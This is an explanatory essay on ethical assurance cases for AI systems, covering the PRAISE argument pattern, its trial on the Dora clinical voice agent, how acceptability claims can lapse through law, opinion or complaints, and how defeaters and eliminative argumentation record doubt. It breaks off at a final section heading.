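# Observable signs that an ethical approval of an AI system no longer holds

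## What is an ethical acceptability claim about an AI system, and how can it lapse?

An ethical acceptability claim (an acceptability claim, for short) is the claim that a particular use of an AI system, or a rule the system follows, is ethically acceptable in a given context. The people responsible for a system can make such a claim the main conclusion of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Safety engineers developed assurance cases to argue that reactors, aircraft and railways were safe enough to run. In the 2020s, several research groups began using the same format for ethical questions about AI.

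A hospital or a regulator accepts an argument of this kind on a certain day, based on the law, evidence and expectations of that day, and the system then runs for years. In the meantime, a legislature may pass a statute or complaints may accumulate, and the claim may lapse, meaning that it loses the support it had, even though nobody has changed the software.

### The parts of an assurance case

Safety cases are the oldest kind of assurance case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The reasoning was that a regulator can set goals for a plant, but the company running it is better placed to work out how to meet them. Offshore oil operators took up the practice after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector did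 so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) notes that leading AI developers now give safety cases a prominent place in their safety policies.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, context and the argument that connects them. In their small worked example, the top claim is that a control system is safe. Two subclaims support it: the engineers have dealt sufficiently with every hazard, and they developed the software with rigour that matches those hazards. The first subclaim has one supporting claim for each of three hazards. The engineers argue that one hazard cannot occur, using a formal verification (a mathematical proof) as evidence. For the other two, they argue that the probability is below a limit, using a fault tree, a diagram that combines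 the failure rates of components into a rate for the whole system. The context includes the list of hazards from an earlier analysis and the tolerable levels of risk, which define what "sufficiently" means.

Kelly and McDermid draw this in Goal Structuring Notation, a scheme of boxes and arrows developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A reader can follow the arrows to find which claims would lose support if a given piece of evidence became invalid.

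It is less certain how well safety cases work than their long use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that critics have found little robust evidence for them as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. The same doubts apply to an ethical version of the method.

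### From a stopping distance to an ethical verdict

The US federal brake standard gives an example of a physical top claim, that a car can stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, specifies nearly every condition that could affect the result, including the grip of the test surface, a brake temperature between 65 and 100 °C before the stop, and a pedal force of at most 500 newtons. The driver makes six attempts, and the car passes if at least one is within the limit.

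Somebody made a value judgement in deciding that 70 metres was short enough, but they made it before the test began. Engineers who disagree about whether a car stops in 68 metres can test it again. If regulators tightened the limit to 60 metres, the car would no longer comply, but the claim that it stops in 68 metres would still be true.

The claim that a use of an AI system is acceptable can't be tested directly, the way a claim about a brake can. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists normative arguments as a separate type, alongside causal, comparative and risk-based ones. The top claim in *E-LENS* (2025) is easier to check because it states that a model meets ethical requirements somebody has already defined for its operating environment. It leaves open whether those requirements were the right ones, or still are. Burr and Leslie (2021),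 in *Ethical Assurance*, extend the safety case method to goals such as fairness and explainability, and they want affected people to help build the argument, partly to give it moral legitimacy.

### The PRAISE pattern

The main published template for a claim about overall acceptability is PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) present it in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* as a reusable outline that a team fills in for its own system. The top claim is that people can ethically accept the system's use, given what it is for and where it will run. Context entries specify the purpose, the usage, the system and its surroundings. For the paper's imaginary robo-taxi service, those entries would cover the five-mile-wide district where the taxis run and the usual flow of traffic and pedestrians.

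A further entry defines a use of an AI system as "ethically acceptable" if the affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system in that context. The definition comes from the social contract tradition, and its wording from T. M. Scanlon. Porter and colleagues stress that "reasonably reject" is normative, meaning that an objection counts only if it would be reasonable coming from someone looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reject either. Acceptability therefore differs from acceptance, the observable fact that people tolerate or approve of something. Popularity does not determine whether a product passes the test. For example, a well-liked product can fail if its burdens fall on a few people who get nothing in return.

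The argument for the top claim uses four principles from biomedical ethics. Beneficence means that the affected groups benefit, and non-maleficence means that the use causes no unjustified harm. Respect for human autonomy rules out undue constraints on people's capacity to act for their own reasons. The team records each group's benefits, remaining risks and constraints in three tables, one for each of these principles. Justice, the fourth principle, has priority because the top claim rests directly on the subclaim that benefits, risks and constraints are distributed equitably. The three tables provide the evidence for judging that subclaim. Transparency is a fifth, supporting principle (hence "4+1"), because people need enough accurate information about the system and the decisions behind it to trust the tables.

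The team then works through the tables in stages:

- It looks for unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive compensation. In the robo-taxi case, human taxi drivers who stand to lose their work cannot be left with nothing.
- It checks that the system does not entrench inequalities that already exist, for example by being hard to use for passengers with disabilities.
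- Specialists and stakeholders, or their representatives, go back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until none of them has to make an unpalatable compromise to endorse it. Philosophers call this procedure reflective equilibrium.

If the bad role combinations will not go away, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment is unacceptable, whatever the total benefit.

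The pattern includes subclaims that each benefit and hazard will be monitored for as long as the system is in use, and its evidence is to be updated when the context changes materially. In the robo-taxi example, stakeholders might agree on the condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. Porter and colleagues give no figure for the threshold and do not work out what should happen to the argument once it is crossed. They acknowledge that the pattern's main practical gap is methods of measurement, and that how much psychological harm, lost privacy or discrimination is tolerable remains an open research question.

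Habli and colleagues have since made PRAISE the ethical part of a wider AI safety case, in which the technical arguments about the system and its models support the ethical argument above them. They describe an AI safety case as one that changes with new evidence.

### The trial on Dora

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, tried the pattern on Dora, an automated voice agent that telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, such as the check-up after cataract surgery. Twelve UK National Health Service trusts had commissioned Dora at the time. Three authors were from the University of York and three were from Dora's developer, Ufonia. They worked through the argument in four workshops.

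Dora did well on the usual measures. In one study, it caught 94% of the cases in which an ophthalmologist who didn't know Dora's decision saw a need for follow-up, and it correctly cleared 86% of the rest. In another, 170 patients gave it a median score of 9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend it. The workshops drew attention to the position of frontline clinicians. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, and individual clinicians have little say in that decision and little chance to intervene once calls are under way, yet they might be blamed if a call went wrong. Kaas and colleagues also worried about patients whose first language is not English or who are uncomfortable on the telephone. They suggested offering a call from a human instead, providing a number to ring with concerns, and settling who is responsible for what.

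These findings are good evidence that the pattern can draw attention to neglected people, but weaker evidence that it can establish whether a system is ethically acceptable. The results were interim, and patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators had yet to join. Their absence is a problem because the definition of acceptability depends on what affected people could reasonably reject. The researchers also thought that structural factors might need adjusting before nobody could reasonably object. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* guidance still presents Dora as its example of how the framework is applied.

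### What counts as a lapse

Suppose a hospital then accepted an acceptability claim for Dora on the understanding that the hospital, not the individual clinician, is responsible for errors. Two years later, a court holds a clinician personally liable for following Dora's advice. Dora still gives the same advice with the same accuracy, but the justice argument relied on a table of risks that is now out of date, and a clinician has a better reason to reject the arrangement. The claim has lapsed, meaning that it has lost support it really had.

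The idea has a solid basis in safety engineering. Kelly and McDermid point out that a safety case is valid with respect to the regulations, evidence and context of its time, and that any of the three may change. For instance, after a thrust reverser on a Lauda Air aircraft deployed in flight, a new regulation covered that danger. They also describe a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument assumes that drivers will heed the buzzer, but a driver who hears it more often than necessary may learn to cancel it by reflex, even though the buzzer still works perfectly. Applying this reasoning to an ethical claim extends the published method and is not yet established practice.

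A change to the system itself is a separate matter from a lapse. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) covers how developers who alter a system can work out which evidence is no longer valid. Those developers know what they changed and when, and can do the analysis before release. If Ufonia retrained Dora's language models, it should provide the hospital with that kind of analysis. A lapse involves no release that would trigger a review, so someone has to monitor for changes outside the system.

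An approval can also be wrong from the start, for example because the assessors overlooked a statute already in force or left out a group that plainly bore the risk. Such an approval has not lapsed, because it never had adequate support. It casts doubt on the assessors' other work and on everything done under it since the first day, whereas people were justified in relying on a claim that later lapsed until it did so.

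Some cases are harder to classify. Operating data may show that a system's failure rate was always higher than a careful estimate had put it. The claim that the system was acceptable was then false from the start, but it was, in Burr and Leslie's phrase, "warranted given the available evidence". It has still lapsed, because a claim lapses when it loses its support, whether or not it was ever true. A rise in complaints can mean either that a claim has lapsed or that it never had adequate support, and only the record of what the assessors knew at the time will show which.

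### Five kinds of signal

A signal is something observable outside the argument that bears on an acceptability claim. Five kinds recur:

- New legislation may forbid what the system does, or require something that it fails to do.
- Changed regulator guidance may alter what an existing law is taken to demand in practice.
- A court ruling may settle who owes a duty to whom, or who pays when things go wrong.
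- A shift in public opinion may mean that people no longer tolerate a use that they once approved of.
- Accumulating complaints and incidents may reveal harms, or people bearing them, that the argument did not allow for.

One signal can also trigger another. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on assurance cases for AI, carries a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Anyone who cited the guidance as context for an approval has reason to check it again, but the notice does not by itself show that the approved use has become unacceptable. Whether an observed fact can defeat an ethical claim is a separate question. Engineers use a device called a defeater to record a reason for doubt before anyone has resolved it.

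### A hypothetical rule for an AI assistant

In the hypothetical example used below, a company offers an AI assistant to the general public. Occasionally a user confides something that suggests their life is in danger, and the assistant must resolve a conflict between protecting the user's privacy and protecting their life. Its rule is to urge the user to seek help, give contacts for people and services that can provide it, and tell no one else. The acceptability claim is that following this rule is ethically acceptable for this assistant and this public.

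A bereaved parent might object that one message to the family would have saved a life. A user might answer that they would never have spoken openly to an assistant that could report them. Under the PRAISE definition, each has to show that their objection is reasonable given what the other stands to lose, however strongly they object.

Real products have begun to offer an option in between. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026) reported in May that adult users of ChatGPT could nominate a person whom OpenAI may notify over serious self-harm concerns. The feature is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* presents it as an addition to crisis lines, not a replacement for them. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, trained staff review the situation before any alert goes out, and the contact receives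 no transcript. A critic of telling no one can now point to an alternative that depends on the user's consent, although the feature doesn't contradict the hypothetical rule for a user who has nominated nobody.

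## Can an observed fact defeat an ethical claim?

Statutes, opinion polls and complaint logs record what legislators, respondents and customers have done, while a claim that an AI system is acceptable is about what people ought to permit. Many philosophers hold that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. If they are right, most of the public could turn against a hospital's telephone agent, and that fact by itself would not entail anything about whether the hospital should keep using it.

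Philosophers call this principle Hume's Law, after a passage in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, though Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that interpreters disagree about how to read it. The logician Arthur Prior proposed a counterexample. From the premise that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. But according to a review of the logician Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the inference is just as valid with "pampered" in place of "shot", so it gives no guidance on how to treat New Zealanders. Russell (2022) proved a precise version of the principle in *How to prove Hume's Law*, so an assurance team is unlikely to get round the objection by clever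 logic.

The PRAISE pattern is especially exposed to this problem because its test is whether affected people could reasonably reject something, whether or not they actually do. A thousand complaints therefore don't establish that even one of the objections is reasonable. A company could use this point to dismiss any protest. But Porter and colleagues want stakeholders to consider technical, financial and legal judgements when they deliberate, so they must think that facts bear on the verdict somehow.

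### The missing premise

*Barriers to Implication* compares Hume's Law with a less controversial principle from Bertrand Russell, that no set of particular statements entails a general one. The comparison helps because nobody concludes from Russell's principle that particular observations are useless. If an inspector finds that wards 1 to 12 are clean, it doesn't follow that every ward in the hospital is clean, but it does once we add that the hospital has no other wards.

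In an ethical argument, the missing part is a bridging premise, which links an observed fact to an ethical conclusion. In the robo-taxi example, the reasoning might go:

1. The air along the taxi routes is now worse than the agreed threshold.
2. If the air becomes worse than the threshold, residents could reasonably reject the service.
3. Therefore, residents could reasonably reject the service, and it is not ethically acceptable.

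This argument is consistent with Hume's Law because the premise in line 2 is normative. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute either the air measurements or that premise.

The original approval also needed bridging premises to get from facts, such as cleaner air and fewer accidents, to an ethical verdict. If one of those facts turns out to be false, the approval loses support by the standards of the people who gave it, and the critic does not have to add any ethical premises. The critic also has less to prove than the objection suggests. To show that an approval has lapsed, they need only show that the reasons for it no longer hold, which is easier than showing that the use is wrong.

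Bridging premises still don't remove the ethical controversy, because somebody has to defend line 2. Some kinds of premise are harder to defend than others, and three kinds matter most for laws, polls and complaints.

### Definitions, evidence and omissions

The simplest link between a fact and an ethical claim is a definition. If a claim includes the words "lawful where it is used", a statute that forbids the use makes the claim false. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of battery cages for hens, which the European Union outlawed. After the ban, a farmer could no longer truthfully claim that such cages met the legal standard for animal welfare. The paper points out that legislators may have translated the same value into different requirements, without people valuing animal welfare more or understanding it differently.

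The ban is a much worse guide to whether the cages were ethically acceptable. The hens were no worse off on the day it took effect than on the day before, so if the cages were wrong, they were wrong earlier. A definition of ethical acceptability that requires lawfulness can even give the opposite of the right answer. Suppose a government orders AI assistants to hand over the names of users who confide that they are gay. An assistant that refuses is breaking the law there, but its refusal is hardly unethical. A team that wants its argument to reflect the law should therefore state lawfulness as a condition separate from ethical acceptability. The PRAISE definition does not mention the law.

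Another kind of premise treats an observed attitude as evidence of reasons that people have. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a procedure for deciding when this is legitimate. Policymakers first screen data on public attitudes to remove responses that depend on mood or question wording. They then check whether the remaining attitudes fit the main moral theories.

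Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to the Moral Machine study, which collected over 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Respondents around the world preferred to save more people over fewer. Utilitarians would agree, because they want the most well-being overall. Contractualists would agree too. They ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian, and saving the greater number gives each person a better chance of surviving. When a widespread attitude fits theories with such different starting points, it is plausible that respondents were reacting to a genuine reason.

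The same respondents also preferred to save women over men. Contractualists would reject this preference because someone who did not know their own sex would want an equal chance of being saved. Utilitarians would reject it too, unless sex reliably affected well-being. A German government ethics commission prohibits any distinction based on personal features in unavoidable accidents. The preference comes from the same survey as the preference for saving more people and is just as global, but it is good evidence only of what people prefer. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for dealing with attitudes that some theories support and others reject, and many disputes about AI will involve such attitudes.

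A critic can also use a fact to show that the original deliberation left out a group or a harm. Engineers designed wind turbines primarily for sustainability, and studies later found that the noise could cause nuisance and mental health problems for people living nearby. Suppose a team had used a PRAISE-style argument to approve a wind farm, but had left the neighbours' health out of the table of risks. The approval would lose support as soon as the team learned of these effects, because nobody had asked whether the neighbours could reasonably reject the turbines. The critic's premise is that an approval is justified only if the deliberation covered everyone who bears a serious burden. This is the easiest of the premises to defend, because the critic does not have to say what the verdict should have been.

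A complaint does not defeat an ethical claim if it concerns a burden that the team had already weighed. Suppose the robo-taxi team recorded that human drivers would lose work, and the council paid for their retraining. Angry letters from drivers on launch day would add no new risk to the table, but evidence that the retraining doesn't lead to jobs would add one. A complaint from an image labeller reveals an omission only if the team was obliged to consider labellers, and that is an ethical question. Porter and colleagues ask whether an argument should cover the people who mine the minerals and label the training images, or future generations. They worry that a narrow scope, which keeps the work manageable, can become "wilful myopia".

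### Acceptance and acceptability

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook ethical problems, particularly when risks cross borders or generations. People who are not yet born can't complain or answer a survey. His test case is a nuclear waste repository shared between countries. 4TU's *multinational nuclear waste repositories*, a Dutch research project description, explains that disposal used to be a national responsibility and that sharing it raises new ethical issues. A host region might vote for such a repository because it brings jobs. The vote would show acceptance, but it would not settle whether one country may bury its waste in another, or what either country owes the people who will live above it in a thousand years.

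Taebi is just as critical of ethical analysis done without consulting stakeholders, because it typically lacks empirical input that a thorough evaluation needs. He regards acceptance and acceptability as mostly complementary, and suggests combining them through wide reflective equilibrium. This is the back-and-forth procedure that PRAISE also uses, with background theories about people and society included. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* classes this procedure as coherentist, meaning that a moral judgement is valid if it, the general principles and the background theory support one another. In such a method any principle can be disputed, whereas a foundational approach depends entirely on a few principles that are supposedly beyond dispute.

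Philosophers at Delft University of Technology, where Taebi works, have used the same idea to explain how acceptance can matter despite Hume's Law. On their coherentist account, no amount of acceptance entails acceptability, but a change in acceptance can give people reason to revise a set of beliefs that used to fit together. If patients began to hang up on Dora, the hospital's deliberators might revise their judgement that the calls respect patients' autonomy. Or they might find that patients were hanging up because of a false rumour about recordings, correct the rumour, and leave the verdict unchanged.

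On this account, the two notions are also less separate than the labels "fact" and "value" suggest. Both may be thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" does. For example, someone who says that patients have accepted a system usually implies that the patients understood it and had a choice.

A well-known weakness of coherentism is that people who start from different judgements can end up with different coherent sets. Coherentism explains how acceptance can count, but it doesn't guarantee that people will agree on how much it counts.

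In slides from a later talk, ICRP's *Ethics of nuclear waste management*, Taebi calls social acceptance a necessary but not sufficient criterion for good governance. There is some empirical support for the claim that it is not sufficient. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, an exploratory study of three projects that introduced the reuse of water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy does not ensure ethical acceptability. Whether social acceptance is necessary is more contentious. If ethical acceptability required it, a prejudiced majority could veto any system that served a minority. It is more plausible as a requirement of good governance, because authorities who impose a technology on an unwilling public have a legitimacy problem even if the technology is otherwise justified. Savulescu and colleagues hold the milder view that fit with public preferences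 is some reason in favour of a policy, which other reasons can outweigh.

Public behaviour also does not always show what people think. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each wrongly believes that the others support it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for instance, female genital cutting is widespread although surveys find low support for it. Use of an AI system without complaint is therefore weak evidence of approval. If acceptance then collapses, people may only have discovered how many others shared their doubts, without changing their own minds.

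### What a majority can tell

The best mathematical argument for trusting majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same probability, *p*, of answering correctly, and that the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

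With *p* = 0.6, the majority of three voters is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. For 101 voters, the probability is about 98%. When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With *p* = 0.4, the majority of 101 voters has about a 2% chance of being right.

The majority's reliability depends largely on voters making independent errors. Suppose the 101 voters form three blocs of roughly equal size, and everyone in a bloc repeats what one commentator says. If each commentator is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, as if only three people had voted. People who learned about an AI system from the same viral video do not make independent errors, and neither do respondents who all answer the same misleading question. This is another reason to screen out the effects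 of wording, as Savulescu and colleagues recommend. Agreement between different cultures is more impressive than agreement within one, partly because their members are less likely to share the same sources of error.

The requirement that voters do better than chance is harder to check in ethics. Savulescu and colleagues recall that certain views about the subordination of women, or the treatment of heretics, were once held almost universally. On such questions *p*, the probability that a voter is right, was evidently below chance, so a larger poll would only have made the majority more certain to be wrong.

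Voters must also be judging what is ethical, not what suits them. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine researchers, 76% of participants said they would prefer driverless cars to save the most lives. When participants rated their willingness to buy such a car on a scale of 1 to 100, they gave 50 to one that would protect them and their family, and a median of 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

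### Does disagreement lower confidence?

Sometimes people who know the facts disagree, with no clear majority. Philosophers are divided on whether you should become less confident in a moral view when you find that equally informed and careful people reject it.

Conciliationists think you should become less confident in your view when someone as careful and well informed as you disagrees. If two equally careful surveyors measure a wall and get different lengths, at least one has made a mistake, and neither has independent grounds for blaming the other. A surveyor who dismissed the other figure because it conflicted with their own would be assuming that their own was right. Conciliationists say the same about ethical disagreements, such as when a clinician and a patient representative have studied the same tables of benefits and risks and disagree about whether to deploy Dora.

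Their opponents, who defend a "steadfast" view, reply that good reasons justify a moral belief, and that someone who has weighed them properly need not compromise with someone who has not. They also doubt that people can identify their equals in ethics. A third party can check a surveyor's record with a better instrument, but there is no such check on moral reliability. They object, too, that conciliation seems to require an early abolitionist, surrounded by educated defenders of slavery, to become less sure that slavery was wrong. Conciliationists can answer that many of those defenders profited from slavery or had never listened to an enslaved person, so they were not the abolitionist's equals on the question.

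That is a good answer, and it means the quality of a disagreement matters more than its size. Both sides can agree that objections based on ignorance or self-interest should have little effect on anyone's confidence. An assurance team can act on this without settling the rest of the debate. It should give more attention to patients who have read the evidence and still object than to a larger number who have only seen a headline.

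A team looking for a lapse should also check whether the disagreement is new, because a dispute that the assessors knew about and took into account is no sign that anything has changed. The subject of the disagreement also matters. Savulescu and colleagues would give public attitudes a much greater role where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where there is ethical consensus. By that standard, a swing in opinion about how to balance confidentiality against the protection of life deserves attention, but a swing against serving an ethnic minority does not.

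### Have the facts changed, or the values?

New technology can change what people value. Philosophers call this technomoral change, and the contraceptive pill is their standard example. Tsjalling Swierstra and his co-authors hold that people mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a technology disturbs a routine, they say, people begin to argue about it, and a new routine may result.

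Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, think this misses what makes some changes so disruptive. Routines can change quietly, and a technology can cause an uproar before anyone has used it. They emphasise moral uncertainty, in which people no longer know which values apply or how to apply them. For anyone monitoring an approval, this means that neither controversy nor its absence shows whether values have changed.

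In *Design for value change*, Van de Poel (2018) proposed a taxonomy of the ways values can change once a technology is in use. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe five. The last column of the table extends their work to assurance cases.

| Change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues | What a team might need to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Whether the argument covers that value at all |
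| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health of people living near wind turbines | The lists of harms and of those who bear them |
| Priorities shift | More weight on protecting cyclists and pedestrians in car design | How the team balanced one group's risk against another's |
| A value takes on a new meaning | Privacy as control of data, where it once meant a room of one's own | What the team measured |
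| Requirements change | The EU ban on battery cages | The standards that the system has to meet |

The examples mix changes in what people believe with changes in what they have good reason to believe, and van de Poel separates the two. A descriptive account explains why people's values changed, while a normative account is used to judge whether the change was for the better. The change may be moral progress, moral regress, or neutral, or it may be unclear which of these it is.

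In the Netherlands, 40% of women used the pill by 1976. Doctors who had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because they feared contributing to abortions had become willing to prescribe the pill, which was reliable. Individual attitudes to sex had begun to shift before the pill arrived. Public views of what was acceptable changed, but van de Poel sees no obvious factor that would have changed what *was* acceptable. If he is right, either the older condemnation was always mistaken or the public moved away from the correct view.

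Whether values can change depends on what they are. If they come down to people's desires, they can change when desires do. Realists, who think that values exist independently of anyone's mind, usually regard them as fixed. Van de Poel suggests setting this question aside and treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable. Some people felt that Google Glass, a camera worn on the face, intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording. Their experience gave designers a reason to think that privacy involves shared space as well as information. An approval that considered only data collection would then lose support, whether the spatial aspect of privacy was new or had merely gone unnoticed.

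An approval may lapse because the facts changed, because the values changed, or because it was mistaken from the start. One way to tell these apart, which is a proposal and not established practice, is to ask whether the original assessors would still have approved the system if they had today's evidence but kept their original standards.

- If they would have refused because of something that was already true on the day of approval, the approval was always mistaken, even if the assessors could not have known it at the time.
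- If they would refuse now because of something that became true later, the facts have changed.
- If they would still approve, the critics have different values from the assessors, and somebody needs to argue about whose values are better supported.

A study of the hypothetical assistant that tells no one when a user's life seems to be in danger might find that users in crisis have never used the contacts it gives them. In that case, the approval was mistaken from the start, and the company may owe something to the people it failed. Alternatively, engineers might develop a reliable way to alert a person the user has chosen in advance. That change in the facts would give a bereaved parent a stronger objection than before, but only to what the company does from then on. Or the public might come to rank saving a life above keeping a confidence, with no new evidence about either. A poll could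 record that shift accurately, but the company would still need an argument that the new ranking is better than the old one.

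## How do assurance arguments record a reason for doubt and settle it?

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. Engineers attach it to the part of the assurance case that it challenges, then investigate it much as they would any other claim. The term comes from philosophers such as John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, which is reasonable but not conclusive. For example, if a nurse tells you that a patient is asleep, you have good reason to believe it until you see the patient walking around. Arguments for acceptability claims are nearly always defeasible, since nobody can prove that a list of benefits and risks is complete.

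### Three ways to attack an argument

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies Pollock's ideas to assurance cases. It uses an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, such as evidence that Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premise, such as evidence that Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda. In that case, being born there did not make him British, though he might have become British later by living in the UK.

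Pollock described those two kinds. Goodenough and colleagues add a third, undermining defeaters, which they credit to Henry Prakken. These attack the premise, as in "Harry was really born in London."

Ethical arguments can fail in the same ways. Suppose a hospital argues that Dora, the automated telephone agent, does not unduly constrain patients' autonomy because any patient can ask for a call from a human.

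- **Rebutting:** Dora tells patients that they have no right to another appointment, when in fact they do. Misleading them in this way constrains their autonomy, whoever else they could have talked to.
- **Undercutting:** A call from a human takes six weeks longer to arrive. Patients can ask for one, as the premise says, but a choice with that penalty may not be much of a choice.
- **Undermining:** The hospital has closed the telephone line on which patients could ask for a human.

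The hospital could correct the script, shorten the wait or reopen the line, but each repair would fix only one of the three problems. The closed line is the easiest defeater to prove because anyone can dial the number. The other two depend on ethical judgements about what constrains a patient's autonomy and how long a wait must be to make a choice unfair.

### Counting the doubts

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and removing them one by one. Francis Bacon proposed the method for science in 1620, and L. Jonathan Cohen later developed a way to score it. If people have identified *n* reasons for doubt and removed *i* of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*".

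In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. The reviewers may have looked at an old design or done the job badly. The logs may be inaccurate, cover too few trials, or come from unusual users or unusual conditions. In the example, engineers have removed four of these six doubts, all but the last two, so the score is 4|6.

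A branch of the argument ends when it reaches a claim so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. The doubt about the reviewers' work, for instance, ends with the claim that they followed accepted practice for such reviews. Somebody could doubt that too, and Goodenough and colleagues accept that further doubts are always possible in principle. Deciding when to stop is harder in ethics, because a claim that seems obvious to a company may not seem so to a bereaved parent.

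A Baconian probability counts the doubts removed out of those identified, so it is not a probability despite its name. A score of 0|6 means that nobody has removed any of the six doubts yet, whereas an ordinary probability of zero would mean that the claim is false. You also can't simplify 2|4 to 1|2, because the first leaves two doubts and the second leaves one.

The score also depends on how the engineers choose to divide the argument. Goodenough and colleagues imagine a small program with four blocks of code and two possible paths through them. A single successful test runs through three of the blocks. If the engineers argue block by block that the program has no glaring errors, the test raises the score from 0|4 to 3|4. If they argue path by path, the same test raises it to 1|2, and either way one doubt remains. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing a glaring error,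 the test raises the ordinary probability that the program has none only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

A team therefore can't use these scores to compare two arguments and shouldn't report 4|6 as "67% ethical". The simple count also treats every doubt as equally important, a limitation Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge. The list of remaining doubts is much more useful than the score, and they say it is their main interest.

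When somebody discovers a new doubt, *n* goes up, so a claim at 6|6 drops to 6|7 even though all the earlier work is still good. This would happen to an approval of Dora if a court ruling exposed clinicians to a liability nobody had considered. A change in the world can also bring back a doubt the team had removed, as when a hospital closes the line for requesting a human. It would be natural to extend the count to this case by lowering *i*, so that 6|6 becomes 5|6.

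The eliminative method also requires someone to say which doubt a favourable result removes before the result counts as evidence. Dora's high ratings from patients help to remove the doubt about whether patients like the calls, but another thousand high ratings wouldn't address the doubt about whether clinicians might take the blame for Dora's mistakes.

### What happens in practice

Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, draw on direct experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic management system. Controllers give each aircraft an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. In the example, the argument must show that the system detects duplicate codes and that people resolve them within a tolerable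 number of seconds.

Some of the evidence comes from simulations, which may not have covered a wide enough range of conditions. The engineers can show that the simulation scripts came from real operations, but they lack an analysis of whether the scripts cover the known hazards. The argument therefore records low confidence on this point and specifies in advance that the missing analysis would raise it to high. An ethical argument could record, for example, that interviews with English-speaking patients give low confidence that Dora treats all patients fairly, and that interviews with patients who speak little English would raise that confidence.

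Diemert and colleagues find that there are almost always some doubts about a real system that nobody can fully remove. They mark these doubts as "residual" and leave them visible in the argument. They also note that later reports from the field can make a doubt more credible.

### Indefeasible confidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method that aims for "indefeasible" confidence. A team has this confidence when it has dealt with every doubt it has identified and is sure that no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. It may leave some doubts in place if it has examined them and decided that they do not matter. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same standard to decide when developers and assessors can stop.

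This is demanding for an aircraft and may be impossible for an open-ended ethical claim, because a team that approves an AI assistant knows that a future statute or court ruling could change its mind. The team has a better chance with a narrower claim, that the assistant's rule is acceptable given the law, the evidence and the available alternatives on a stated date. Someone then has to notice when those conditions change.

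### True, false and unsupported

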